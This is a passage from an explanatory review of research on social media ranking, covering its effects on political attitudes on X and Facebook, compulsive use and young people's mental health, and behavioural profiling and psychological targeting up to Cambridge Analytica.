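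*Science* published the critique along with an editorial and a reply from the original team, as Courthouse News reported. The team's paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat is fair, but it greatly limits the finding on attitudes, which compares a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had made unusually cautious. Researchers can't repeat the experiment for the same election with the ordinary ranked feed. The measures were temporary. Some Facebook employees say the company withdrew them for the sake of growth, according to reporting that Bagchi and colleagues cite.

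### Switching the ranking on at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that Nature Asia summarised and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Unlike the Meta study, their experiment was done without the platform's cooperation, and it tested what happens when people start using a ranked feed as well as when they stop. They could do this because X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological feed.

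The polling company YouGov recruited active users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In the final sample of 4,965 people, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked one. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

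The next table gives the effects in standard deviations. For the political attitudes, a positive number means a more conservative answer.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Criminal investigations of Trump are unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
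| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect in the "switched on" column except the last is statistically significant, and none in the "switched off" column is. The combined effect of 0.12 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25.2% considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

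The contents of the two feeds may explain this. The extension that some participants installed captured the first 100 posts under each setting. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. The mix of accounts changed most, with posts by news organisations falling from 26.7% to 11.3% and posts by political activists rising from 21.5% to 27.3%.

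### Why switching it off did not reverse the shift

Taking the ranked feed away did not undo its effect, though it should have done so gradually if the feed works only by what it shows people each day. A small sample doesn't explain this, because the "switched off" group was about three times as large as the other. A reversal as large as the original effect would have produced an effect of about −0.12 on the combined measure, far outside the margin of error around the actual +0.02.

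Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Suppose a woman who has always used the chronological feed switches to the ranked one, sees posts there by five conservative activists, and follows them. If she later switches back, her chronological feed will still include everything the activists post. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years already follows accounts they found through it, so switching it off leaves much of its influence in place.

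The data support the first half of this explanation. Among users who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those moved to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers also examined what participants' chronological feeds would have contained by then. Conservative accounts' share of the posts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed. There was no such difference before the experiment.

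The claim that the effect persisted after the ranking ended, according to Nature Asia's summary, is more of an inference. Nobody in the experiment switched the ranking on and then off again. The researchers infer persistence from different people, who started on the ranked feed and whose attitudes stayed the same without it. Those people may differ from the minority who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed, who were slightly older and better educated and used X more for hard news. Reweighting the sample to balance such traits didn't change the results, but it can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control over what one reads. Many of the chronological users had also presumably seen the ranked feed before, since Twitter introduced it in 2016.

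Gauthier and colleagues also cite experiments in which people left Facebook altogether. Leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking, so by their explanation it should have political effects. A 2018 trial did find that a month without Facebook reduced an index of political polarisation by 0.16 standard deviations. Cunningham argues that this result is weaker than it looks, because the largest contribution to the index came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. The trial's two measures of affective polarisation showed no significant change.

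### Do the Facebook and X results conflict?

The two studies conflict less than the headlines about them suggest. Both teams found no detectable effect on attitudes when they switched a ranking off, and neither found any effect on affective polarisation. The new effect came from switching a ranking on, and it appeared in opinions about current events and priorities, which are probably easier to change than party loyalty. It is also consistent with Milli's finding that ranked tweets made people feel worse about the other side, because Milli measured feelings immediately after each tweet, and such feelings may fade.

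The platforms also differ. Political posts made up 13.5% of Facebook feeds and 5.3% of Instagram feeds in 2020, but about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X. Even allowing for different definitions of "political", a change to the ranking affects far more political material on X. Facebook was using emergency measures designed to favour reliable news, whereas X's ranking showed people less than half as much news from established outlets.

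The two companies also have different owners, which raises the question of whether X's conservative tilt was intended. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Milli's data from February 2023, about four months after Elon Musk bought X. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed, whichever party the reader supported. But the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating and how political an account's tweets were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. In a balanced sample of 376 people, Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 and the ranked feeds of 179.

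These results fit the idea that the tilt is mostly a side effect of rewarding engagement. Twitter's ranking already favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources before Musk took over, according to an earlier experiment on about two million users that the company ran with academics. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi likewise calls the attitude shift a possible by-product of the attention economy. Rewarding engagement might favour the left on another platform or in another country.

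The statistical controls suggest how right-leaning accounts gained their reach, but those accounts still reached more people, so the tilt could still do harm. One of the factors, Musk's attention, depended on his personal choices, and he controlled the platform. Proving that he or his staff intended to favour one side would require evidence from inside the company, which none of these studies had access to.

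### Filter bubbles and YouTube's "rabbit holes"

According to the older "filter bubble" theory, personalised ranking shows people mostly what they already agree with, and this makes them more extreme. On Facebook in 2020, the median American user got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the like-minded share by about a third for 23,377 users during that year's election. These users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance changed measurably.

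On X, ranking seems to show people slightly more from the other side. Efstratiou and colleagues found that people who saw the same accounts were more likely to share a party in the chronological feeds than in the ranked ones. In Gauthier's data, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked ones. But if Epstein is right about replies, people see some of these extra posts because they argued with similar ones. A feed can show people many of their opponents' most irritating posts, whereas supporters of the filter-bubble theory worried that people would hear too little from their opponents.

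The best-known claim about radicalisation is that YouTube's recommender leads viewers down a "rabbit hole" from mild political videos to extreme ones. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues mapped possible such routes in 2020. As Milli and colleagues note, later studies found that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that viewers' own demand plays a part as well as the recommender.

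In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used pairs of automated accounts to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of users' own choices. Both accounts first watched videos from a real person's history. Then one continued to copy that person's choices while the other followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had chosen, especially when those people watched a lot of partisan material.

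The best recent test of whether recommendations change political views is *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), by Naijia Liu and colleagues. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos on policy questions, and varied how strongly its recommendations favoured one side. Across nearly 9,000 participants, the recommendations changed what people watched but had little detectable effect on their opinions. Participants used the site for one sitting, so the result doesn't rule out slow change over years. A small average effect is also compatible with a few people becoming much more extreme, and those people matter most for radicalisation. Still, this evidence gives little support to the strong claim that the recommender regularly turns ordinary viewers into extremists.

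### From one person's feed to a whole country

All the field experiments described here changed individuals' feeds but not the feeds of the people around them, so they would not detect most of any damage that ranking does to public debate as a whole.

The Meta experiments lasted weeks rather than years, changed only part of what participants saw, and didn't change what their friends and families saw. Cunningham therefore guesses that the total effect of social media on affective polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment would measure. If the true effect in the experiments were at the edge of the margin of error, 0.03 standard deviations, the total would be between 0.3 and 0.6. American affective polarisation rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, so the experiments don't rule out a major role for social media in that rise.

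The possibility of an effect isn't evidence that one occurred, and Cunningham himself doubts that social media explains most of the rise in polarisation. The trend began about twenty years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, polarisation grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Several other countries adopted the same platforms without becoming more polarised, and Americans also get a lot of partisan material from cable television and talk radio. This evidence counts against social media as the main cause of the long rise in hostility between the parties. It is much less relevant to shifts in opinion on particular issues, such as those that Gauthier and colleagues measured after seven weeks on X.

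## Do feeds cause compulsive use and damage young people's mental health?

When researchers removed the ranking from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds in 2020, those people spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. Ranking therefore prolongs use, but that isn't harmful in itself. Public debate tends to conflate whether people use feeds more than they want to, whether that use damages their mental health, and whether any harm comes from the ranking and design or from the posts themselves and the pressure of having all one's friends there. The answers to these questions can differ, since someone can waste hours on a feed without becoming depressed, and classmates can make a teenager miserable in a group chat that has no ranking.

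### Features that prolong use

Infinite scroll loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page, so the feed has no natural stopping point. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user acts to stop it. In terms of Kleinberg's model, both make the user more likely to continue to another item on impulse. Personalised ranking makes that next item more tempting.

Notifications and visible like counts work mainly by bringing people back. An internal Meta presentation from May 2020 included a graphic with arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent", according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court in the state's lawsuit against the company. The same presentation described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens". A like count turns approval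 into a number that may go up at any moment, so anyone who has posted has a reason to keep checking. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) quotes a message in which a senior data scientist at Meta compared this kind of irregular reward to a slot machine. A ranked feed also rewards people irregularly, since many posts are dull and a few are very good.

### Do people use feeds more than they want to?

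Economists call a behaviour addictive if it combines habit formation, in which using something more today leads to using it more later, with self-control problems, in which people plan to cut down and then don't. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that measured both. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

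To measure habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still using these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To measure self-control, the researchers let a random group set daily limits on each app, starting the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group set them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which people with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

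Allcott and his co-authors then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Unlike the directly measured fall of 22 minutes, this figure depends on the model's assumptions. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and short videos have become far more common since 2020. The researchers guided people through setting their limits, so a tool that users have to find in a menu would probably have less effect. Participants consistently underestimated their future use, whereas Kleinberg's model assumes that people foresee their impulses.

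People can overuse a product and still gain from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs Americans roughly $20 billion a year, and cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their users. But researchers usually get such valuations by asking people what they would want in return for giving up an app while everyone else keeps it. In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students that question, followed by a modified version of it (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024).

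| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if the other participating students were leaving too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay to have all participating students leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users willing to pay for this | 60% | 46% |

These answers can both be true. If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to a student, then by these averages, being on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$24, and being the only one off it is worth $55 less than that, or −$79. The student can only choose between those two, so staying is better, even with perfect self-control. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out. The researchers also ran the experiment with navigation apps, which users did not want to abolish, so the result doesn't just reflect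 a dislike of technology.

Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually tired of the apps. They thought a campus-wide Instagram deactivation had only about a 45% chance of happening, but those who thought it more likely were even keener on it.

### What Meta measured

In an August 2022 presentation called "Late Night Use", Meta estimated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed "behaviors associated with problematic use overall", and that 7.4% used the app late at night, at times "likely displacing sleep for most people".

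These figures describe behaviour over a single week. They aren't diagnoses and don't show how many of the teenagers wanted to stop. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court doesn't list the behaviours that counted or give cut-offs, and both could change the result a great deal. The count might include a teenager who stays up chatting during the holidays but miss one who regrets every afternoon on the app. Haidt and Rausch cite another internal estimate, that 12.5% of Facebook users had compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. It covers a different platform and adults as well as teenagers, so comparing it with the 18.3% figure doesn't reveal much.

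The documents are better evidence of what Meta knew. Witnesses told the court that as early as 2018 an internal report described autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". An internal email gave "total teen time spent" as the company's overall goal. Meta therefore intended longer use and had known for years that compulsive use was a side effect. The court found in 2026 that the features were still harming teenagers.

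### When Facebook arrived on campus

Overuse might still have little effect on mental health. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, tested for an effect using Facebook's gradual spread across colleges. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges before it admitted the general public in September 2006. The researchers combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health.

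Their method, called difference-in-differences, compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change at colleges still waiting for it. They attributed the difference to Facebook, and estimated that it worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. They calculated that this would raise the share of students with depression by two percentage points, from a baseline of 25%. The effect was strongest among students whose sex, age and similar traits put them at higher risk of mental illness, and diagnoses of depression rose in that group.

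The method works only if the two sets of colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Dean Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts this, because the first colleges to get Facebook were elite universities and the last included many community colleges. Before Facebook existed, the mental health gap between the first and last groups was already about as large as the estimated effect. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.14. Braghieri and his co-authors replied that leaving out the students with the longest exposure could make the effect look too small. Their result is still some of the better evidence of harm, partly because it covers whole communities rather than isolated individuals, but it depends heavily on comparing very different students.

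### When people quit

Randomised experiments avoid that problem. In the largest, which Allcott, Gentzkow and many co-authors ran before the 2020 US election, some people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and the control groups left for one. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and by 0.041 for those who left Instagram. The Instagram result is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests (*Reason*, 2025). Business Today's *Switch off, feel better* (2026) gives an improvement of 0.111 for women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, but that figure comes from an exploratory analysis. Many participants moved their time to other apps, so the experiment measured the effect of leaving one platform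 rather than all of them.

Smaller trials tend to report larger benefits from cutting back on social media. Haidt and Rausch cite a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) of 32 trials with about 170 participants each. It found average improvements of 0.19 standard deviations in depression and 0.28 in anxiety. Small trials may report larger effects because journals are more likely to publish striking results, or because many small trials restricted all social media at once. An earlier meta-analysis by the psychologist Chris Ferguson covered 27 studies and found an average benefit of only 0.088, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.197. When other researchers split Ferguson's studies by length, people felt worse in those that lasted less than a week and better in longer ones, possibly because quitting is unpleasant at first.

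Participants in all these trials know that they have quit, and many have heard that quitting is good for them, which weakens the trials' evidence. Meta raised a similar objection to its own experiment, Project Mercury, in which people who left Facebook for a week in 2020 reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Internal documents quoted by Haidt and Rausch show that the company called off further work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by media coverage. The objection is reasonable, but it was also a reason to design a better test, and few organisations were as able to do so as Meta.

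In the widely reported recent study *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, young adults could choose to give up five platforms for a week. Their symptoms of depression fell by 24.8%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Social media detox boosts mental health, but nuances stand out* (2025). But the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to carry on as usual, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the break. The participants also spent slightly more time on their phones that week, according to The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025).

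Most of this evidence comes from adults, although the public argument is mainly about children. *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, followed 309 families with teenagers for a month, but only through interviews. Born in Bradford (2026), a long-running British research programme, planned to start a randomised trial of restrictions for 12- to 15-year-olds in September 2026 and expects results in spring or summer 2027.

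### What the correlations show

Because experiments on teenagers are scarce, much of the dispute is about surveys. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge think the surveys reveal a serious danger to public health. Other psychologists, including Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, consider the associations small and doubt they show that social media causes depression.

Haidt and Rausch, who openly present "the case for the prosecution", cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. By contrast, Orben and Przybylski calculated in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. A 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found a correlation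 of just 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being.

Haidt and Rausch reply that these averages combine too many different things. In Hancock's own data, the correlation was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Twenge, Haidt and others re-analysed the surveys that Orben and Przybylski used, and found larger associations when they looked only at girls and only at social media.

Much of the disagreement over whether the effect is "small" arises because people quote different figures for the same correlation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.13 means that social media use accounts for only 1.7% of the variation in depression. The same correlation also implies that heavy users have about twice the risk of light users, if both measures follow bell curves and 10% of teenagers are depressed. Under those assumptions,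 13.7% of teenagers whose use is 1.5 standard deviations above average would be depressed, compared with 6.8% of those whose use is 1.5 below.

The disagreement about causes is harder to resolve. Odgers wrote in *Nature* that studies that follow people over time suggest that young people with existing problems use social media more, or use it differently. Haidt and Rausch argue that the studies she cited don't support this, and that in several large samples heavy use came before depression. They accept that some studies find effects in both directions. Even if heavy use came first, trouble at home or with friends could have caused both the heavy use and the depression.

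In the New Mexico case, expert witness Zachary Ward estimated that 26% of the state's young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. Ward drew on the medical literature and a 2023 survey of students, and adjusted for other risk factors the survey recorded. The estimate faces the same difficulty, because it is too high if heavy users also differ in ways the survey missed. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court accepted the estimate as consistent with the rest of the testimony, and rejected the view of Meta's experts that the research doesn't definitively establish causation.

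Scientific bodies disagree as well. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned of social media's risks to young people, while a review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The review accepted that it could harm some teenagers. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, examined three prominent reports on the subject and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped. DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, a review led by Orben, found a lack of high-quality causal evidence.

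Social media could harm some teenagers without having caused the decline in young people's mental health since the early 2010s. The largest falls in young people's well-being have occurred in English-speaking countries, although use is similar elsewhere, according to the University of Oxford's *World Happiness Report 2026 shows complex global picture* (2026). Social media could have contributed to those falls, but something else must explain why they were so much larger in some countries than in others.

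### Are ranking and design to blame?

The strongest evidence is that people use feeds more than they want to, because randomised experiments measured both their behaviour and their willingness to pay for limits. The evidence that use harms mental health is weaker, but most of the longer experiments point to a small average harm. The evidence on the role of ranking and design is weakest, because participants in almost every study give up a whole platform and so lose the ranking, the posts and contact with friends all at once.

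Tests of single features are rare. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Instagram had tried hiding like counts and had seen no change in overall measures of well-being. Allcott and colleagues call for more research that separates addictive features, which users would reject if they could choose in advance, from merely enjoyable ones. As in Kleinberg's model, researchers can't distinguish the two by time spent, so the drop in use without ranking doesn't show whether ranking is addictive or merely enjoyable.

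Some evidence suggests causes other than ranking. Facebook had no feed of content in the period that Braghieri and colleagues studied, so any harm it did to students then did not come from a ranked feed or autoplay. The researchers found signs that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers, and no significant evidence of disruptive internet use. The students Bursztyn studied also stayed on TikTok mainly because others were there. In the British pilots, removing the apps entirely improved teenagers' concentration the most but also disrupted their social lives the most, according to ICT Business' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions*.

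However, the effects of posts are hard to separate from the effects of ranking. In an internal Instagram survey of 50,590 people, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users. Other people made those posts, but if a girl lingers on diet videos, a system that predicts engagement is likely to show her more of them.

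The recommender's role is clearest when it introduces strangers to each other, because it suggests contacts that users might otherwise have had to search for. According to an internal Instagram document from June 2019, teenagers made up 26% of the people the app recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes. In a 2020 chat, a Meta employee attributed 80% of the prohibited connections between adults and minors to the feature People You May Know.

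### Small averages and severe harm

Cases like these affect a minority of users and would barely show up in an average. If Instagram severely worsened the mental health of one user in fifty, by two standard deviations, and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 2 ÷ 50, or 0.04 standard deviations, almost exactly what the deactivation experiment found. The average would be the same if Instagram harmed every user by 0.04 standard deviations, too little for anyone to notice. It could also be the same if Instagram seriously harmed more users but helped others, for example by connecting isolated teenagers with people like them.

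Some evidence suggests that the effects vary from person to person. Facebook's arrival had the largest effect on the students most at risk. In a trial that Haidt and Rausch cite, 220 already distressed young people either cut their social media use to an hour a day for three weeks or carried on as before. Those who cut down became less depressed and anxious. John Torous, who led the detox study, described "wildly different reactions" among its participants.

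Deactivation trials may also miss the people with the most severe problems, because they depend on volunteers who are willing to quit. The main sample in Allcott's first Facebook trial, for instance, included only people who would accept $102 to stay off the site for a month, and the most compulsive users may well have refused.

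## What can be inferred from a person's behaviour, and does targeting on it persuade?

A company can use the kind of records that drive a feed to guess things people have never told it, such as their politics, income or personality. Many people came to fear this profiling in 2018, when they learned that a political consultancy called Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. They feared that software could infer people's personalities from their behaviour, and that anyone who knew a voter's personality could change the voter's mind. Profiling works to some extent, at least on groups, but there is much less evidence that tailoring a message to a profile makes it more persuasive.

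### How a company builds a profile

A retailer might want to know which of its customers are pregnant, as the American chain Target once did. It could collect records of what people do in its shops, on its website and on other sites that carry its trackers. It could then link the records that belong to one person by matching details such as an email address, a loyalty card number, a phone's advertising identifier or a name and date of birth.

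The retailer also needs some customers for whom it already knows the answer, such as women who have signed up for a baby-gift list. Its engineers train a model to predict who is on the list from their shopping and browsing, then apply it to everyone else. A customer who has told the retailer nothing still gets a score, because other women with similar habits did tell it. Keeping quiet about something therefore gives only limited protection.

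A lookalike audience works in much the same way, but nobody has to specify which trait to look for. An advertiser uploads a list of customers, and the platform finds patterns that distinguish them from other users, scores everybody on how well they fit those patterns and offers the advertiser the closest matches. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found that the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU gave personal data to a Canadian firm, AggregateIQ, which used them to create lookalike audiences on Facebook (ICO, 2020). AggregateIQ also built an audience from people who had visited one of the campaign's websites.

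### What Facebook likes gave away

The best-known study of such predictions is now mainly of historical interest. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had installed a personality-test app on Facebook. Each had liked an average of 170 things, such as bands, brands and jokes. The researchers reduced each person's likes, drawn from 55,814 different things, to 100 numbers. They then trained simple models on nine tenths of the volunteers at a time and tested them on the remaining tenth.

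Some of the most informative likes had no obvious connection to the trait they predicted. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker clues, such as liking Britney Spears.

| Distinction | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|
| African American or white American | 0.95 |
| Man or woman | 0.93 |
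| Gay or straight man | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 |
| Gay or straight woman | 0.75 |
| Parents separated or together until the user was 21 | 0.60 |

An AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.88 means that if someone picked one gay man and one straight man at random, the model would give the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The figure doesn't mean that the model is right about 88% of men. A company that uses such a model starts with a large crowd, in which one of the groups may be rare, rather than with one man from each group.

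In the study, 4.3% of the men were labelled gay, or 43 in every 1,000. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off low enough to include 34 of those 43 men would also include about 197 straight men, so about 15% of the men above it would be gay. Even among the 43 men with the highest scores, about 17 would be gay.

An advertiser might be happy with this, because 15% is more than three times the share in the whole group and a wasted advertisement costs little. The consequences would be far more serious if the police used the model in a country that punishes homosexuality. Kosinski and his co-authors warned that such predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life "even if incorrect".

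The models were worse at predicting personality. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness to new experiences, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. The openness figure was close to 0.50, the correlation between two sittings of the same questionnaire, but partly because the questionnaire itself was unreliable.

### Language models and commercial segments

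Language models have made this kind of inference easier, because they can guess traits from a person's writing without first being trained on people whose traits are known. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred personality from Facebook posts with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33, according to a summary in *Can LLMs Assess Personality* (2026). That is no better than older methods, since a meta-analysis cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 for models that used social media data.

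Predictions that correlate at 0.3 with a trait are useful for choosing among a million people but unreliable for any one of them. If predicted and actual scores both follow bell curves, a company using them to sort people into more and less extraverted than average would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Language models can also judge personality less accurately than a guess that ignores the individual. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) tested a model on the online behaviour of 46 people who had rated their own personalities from 1 to 5. When the model estimated the scores directly, it was wrong by an average of 0.945 points. Guessing the published population average for everyone would have given an average error of 0.836. The model seemed to turn ambiguous behaviour into stereotypes. Combining several interpretations of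 each person gave better results, but 46 people are too few to show how much better. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable* (2026) notes that people routinely disclose sensitive things in chatbot conversations, so these might support more accurate profiles.

Advertisers often buy ready-made segments, such as "sports fans", from data brokers. In 2019 Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield published tests of more than 90 segments from 19 brokers. Compared with choosing people at random, the segments improved the chance of reaching someone with the desired attribute by between 0% and 77% on average, depending on the attribute. If 30% of people are sports fans, between 30% and 53% of the people in a "sports fans" segment would be. The researchers concluded that many segments weren't worth the extra cost. A wrong label can still matter to the person it's applied to, especially if a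 company uses it to decide what to offer them.

### Do advertisements work better when they match personality?

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether targeting people by personality persuades them, using real advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers target personality directly, so the researchers targeted people by likes that were typical of a trait. Liking the science-fiction series "Stargate", for example, was typical of introverts.

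The first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, used some advertisements written for extraverted women and others written for introverted women, and showed both kinds to both audiences. The second did the same for a crossword app, with openness as the trait. The third, for a puzzle game whose likely players were mostly introverts, compared the company's standard advertisement with a calmer one that suggested winding down after a hard day.

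| Campaign | Compared with | Sales or installs per 100,000 people, matching advertisement | Sales or installs per 100,000 people, other advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Mismatched advertisement | 15.1 | 9.8 |
| Crossword app | Mismatched advertisement | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | Standard advertisement | 374 | 324 |

The beauty result became famous as a 50% increase in purchases, which amounted to about five more buyers per 100,000 women reached. This was still worthwhile for the retailer, which spent about £8 on advertising per sale with matching advertisements and between £10 and £16 with mismatched ones. But matching made no difference to how many women clicked, which is odd if it made the advertisements more appealing. In the crossword campaign, matching helped only with people low in openness.

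The first two comparisons also exaggerate the practical benefit, because no advertiser would deliberately send introverts an advertisement written for extraverts. The realistic alternative is a good generic advertisement, and only the puzzle game campaign made that comparison. Its calmer wording may simply have been better overall, although the researchers say they found evidence against this.

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection. The researchers had chosen the audiences, but Facebook's ad delivery system chose which people within each audience saw each advertisement. Such systems try to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it, so the introverts who saw one advertisement may have differed from those who saw the other.

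A made-up example shows how this could produce the whole result. Suppose that keen beauty shoppers buy at a rate of 30 per 100,000 and other women at 5, whichever advertisement they see. If 40% of the women who see the matching advertisement are keen shoppers, the average rate is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15 per 100,000. If only 20% of those who see the mismatched one are, it is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. This is almost exactly the observed difference, even though the wording of the advertisements had no effect on what anyone bought.

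In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues accepted that delivery systems can distort field studies but thought this unlikely to explain their results. Sales in the beauty campaign give them some support. Both kinds of advertisement sold more to the matching audience, so Facebook can't have produced the result just by finding better customers for one advertisement or within one audience. It would have had to find better customers for each matching pair, which is possible because a delivery system can learn separately who responds to each advertisement in each audience.

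*The A-B Test Deception* explains that the platforms' own tools for comparing advertisements have the same flaw, because they can deliver each advertisement to a different mix of people. An advertiser may not care why a campaign sold more, but these experiments can't establish that a message persuades people more when it matches their personality.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was the main brand of the British group SCL, whose chief executive, Alexander Nix, sold data and advertising services to political campaigns. Its best-known data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who had written a Facebook quiz app called "thisisyourdigitallife". About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their friends unless the friends had changed their privacy settings. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people.

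Facebook had made this possible by letting apps collect data about users' friends. In April 2014 it began to restrict the practice but gave existing apps a grace period. In May, Kogan asked to keep his access for longer. Facebook refused because his request would breach its terms, but it let the app keep collecting data until the grace period ended. By then, the company knew that users' friends were exposed as a side effect and had let this continue for a time. In June, Kogan's company signed a contract to sell the data, or predictions made from them, to SCL.

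Kogan's company used quiz answers and likes to model the personalities of the app's users and their friends. It matched the results to American voters by name, date of birth and location, and eventually supplied SCL with data on about 30 million of them. SCL combined this data with voter files and consumer data it had bought from brokers, then predicted each person's partisanship and views. It used the scores to sort similar people into groups that a campaign could target with advertisements.

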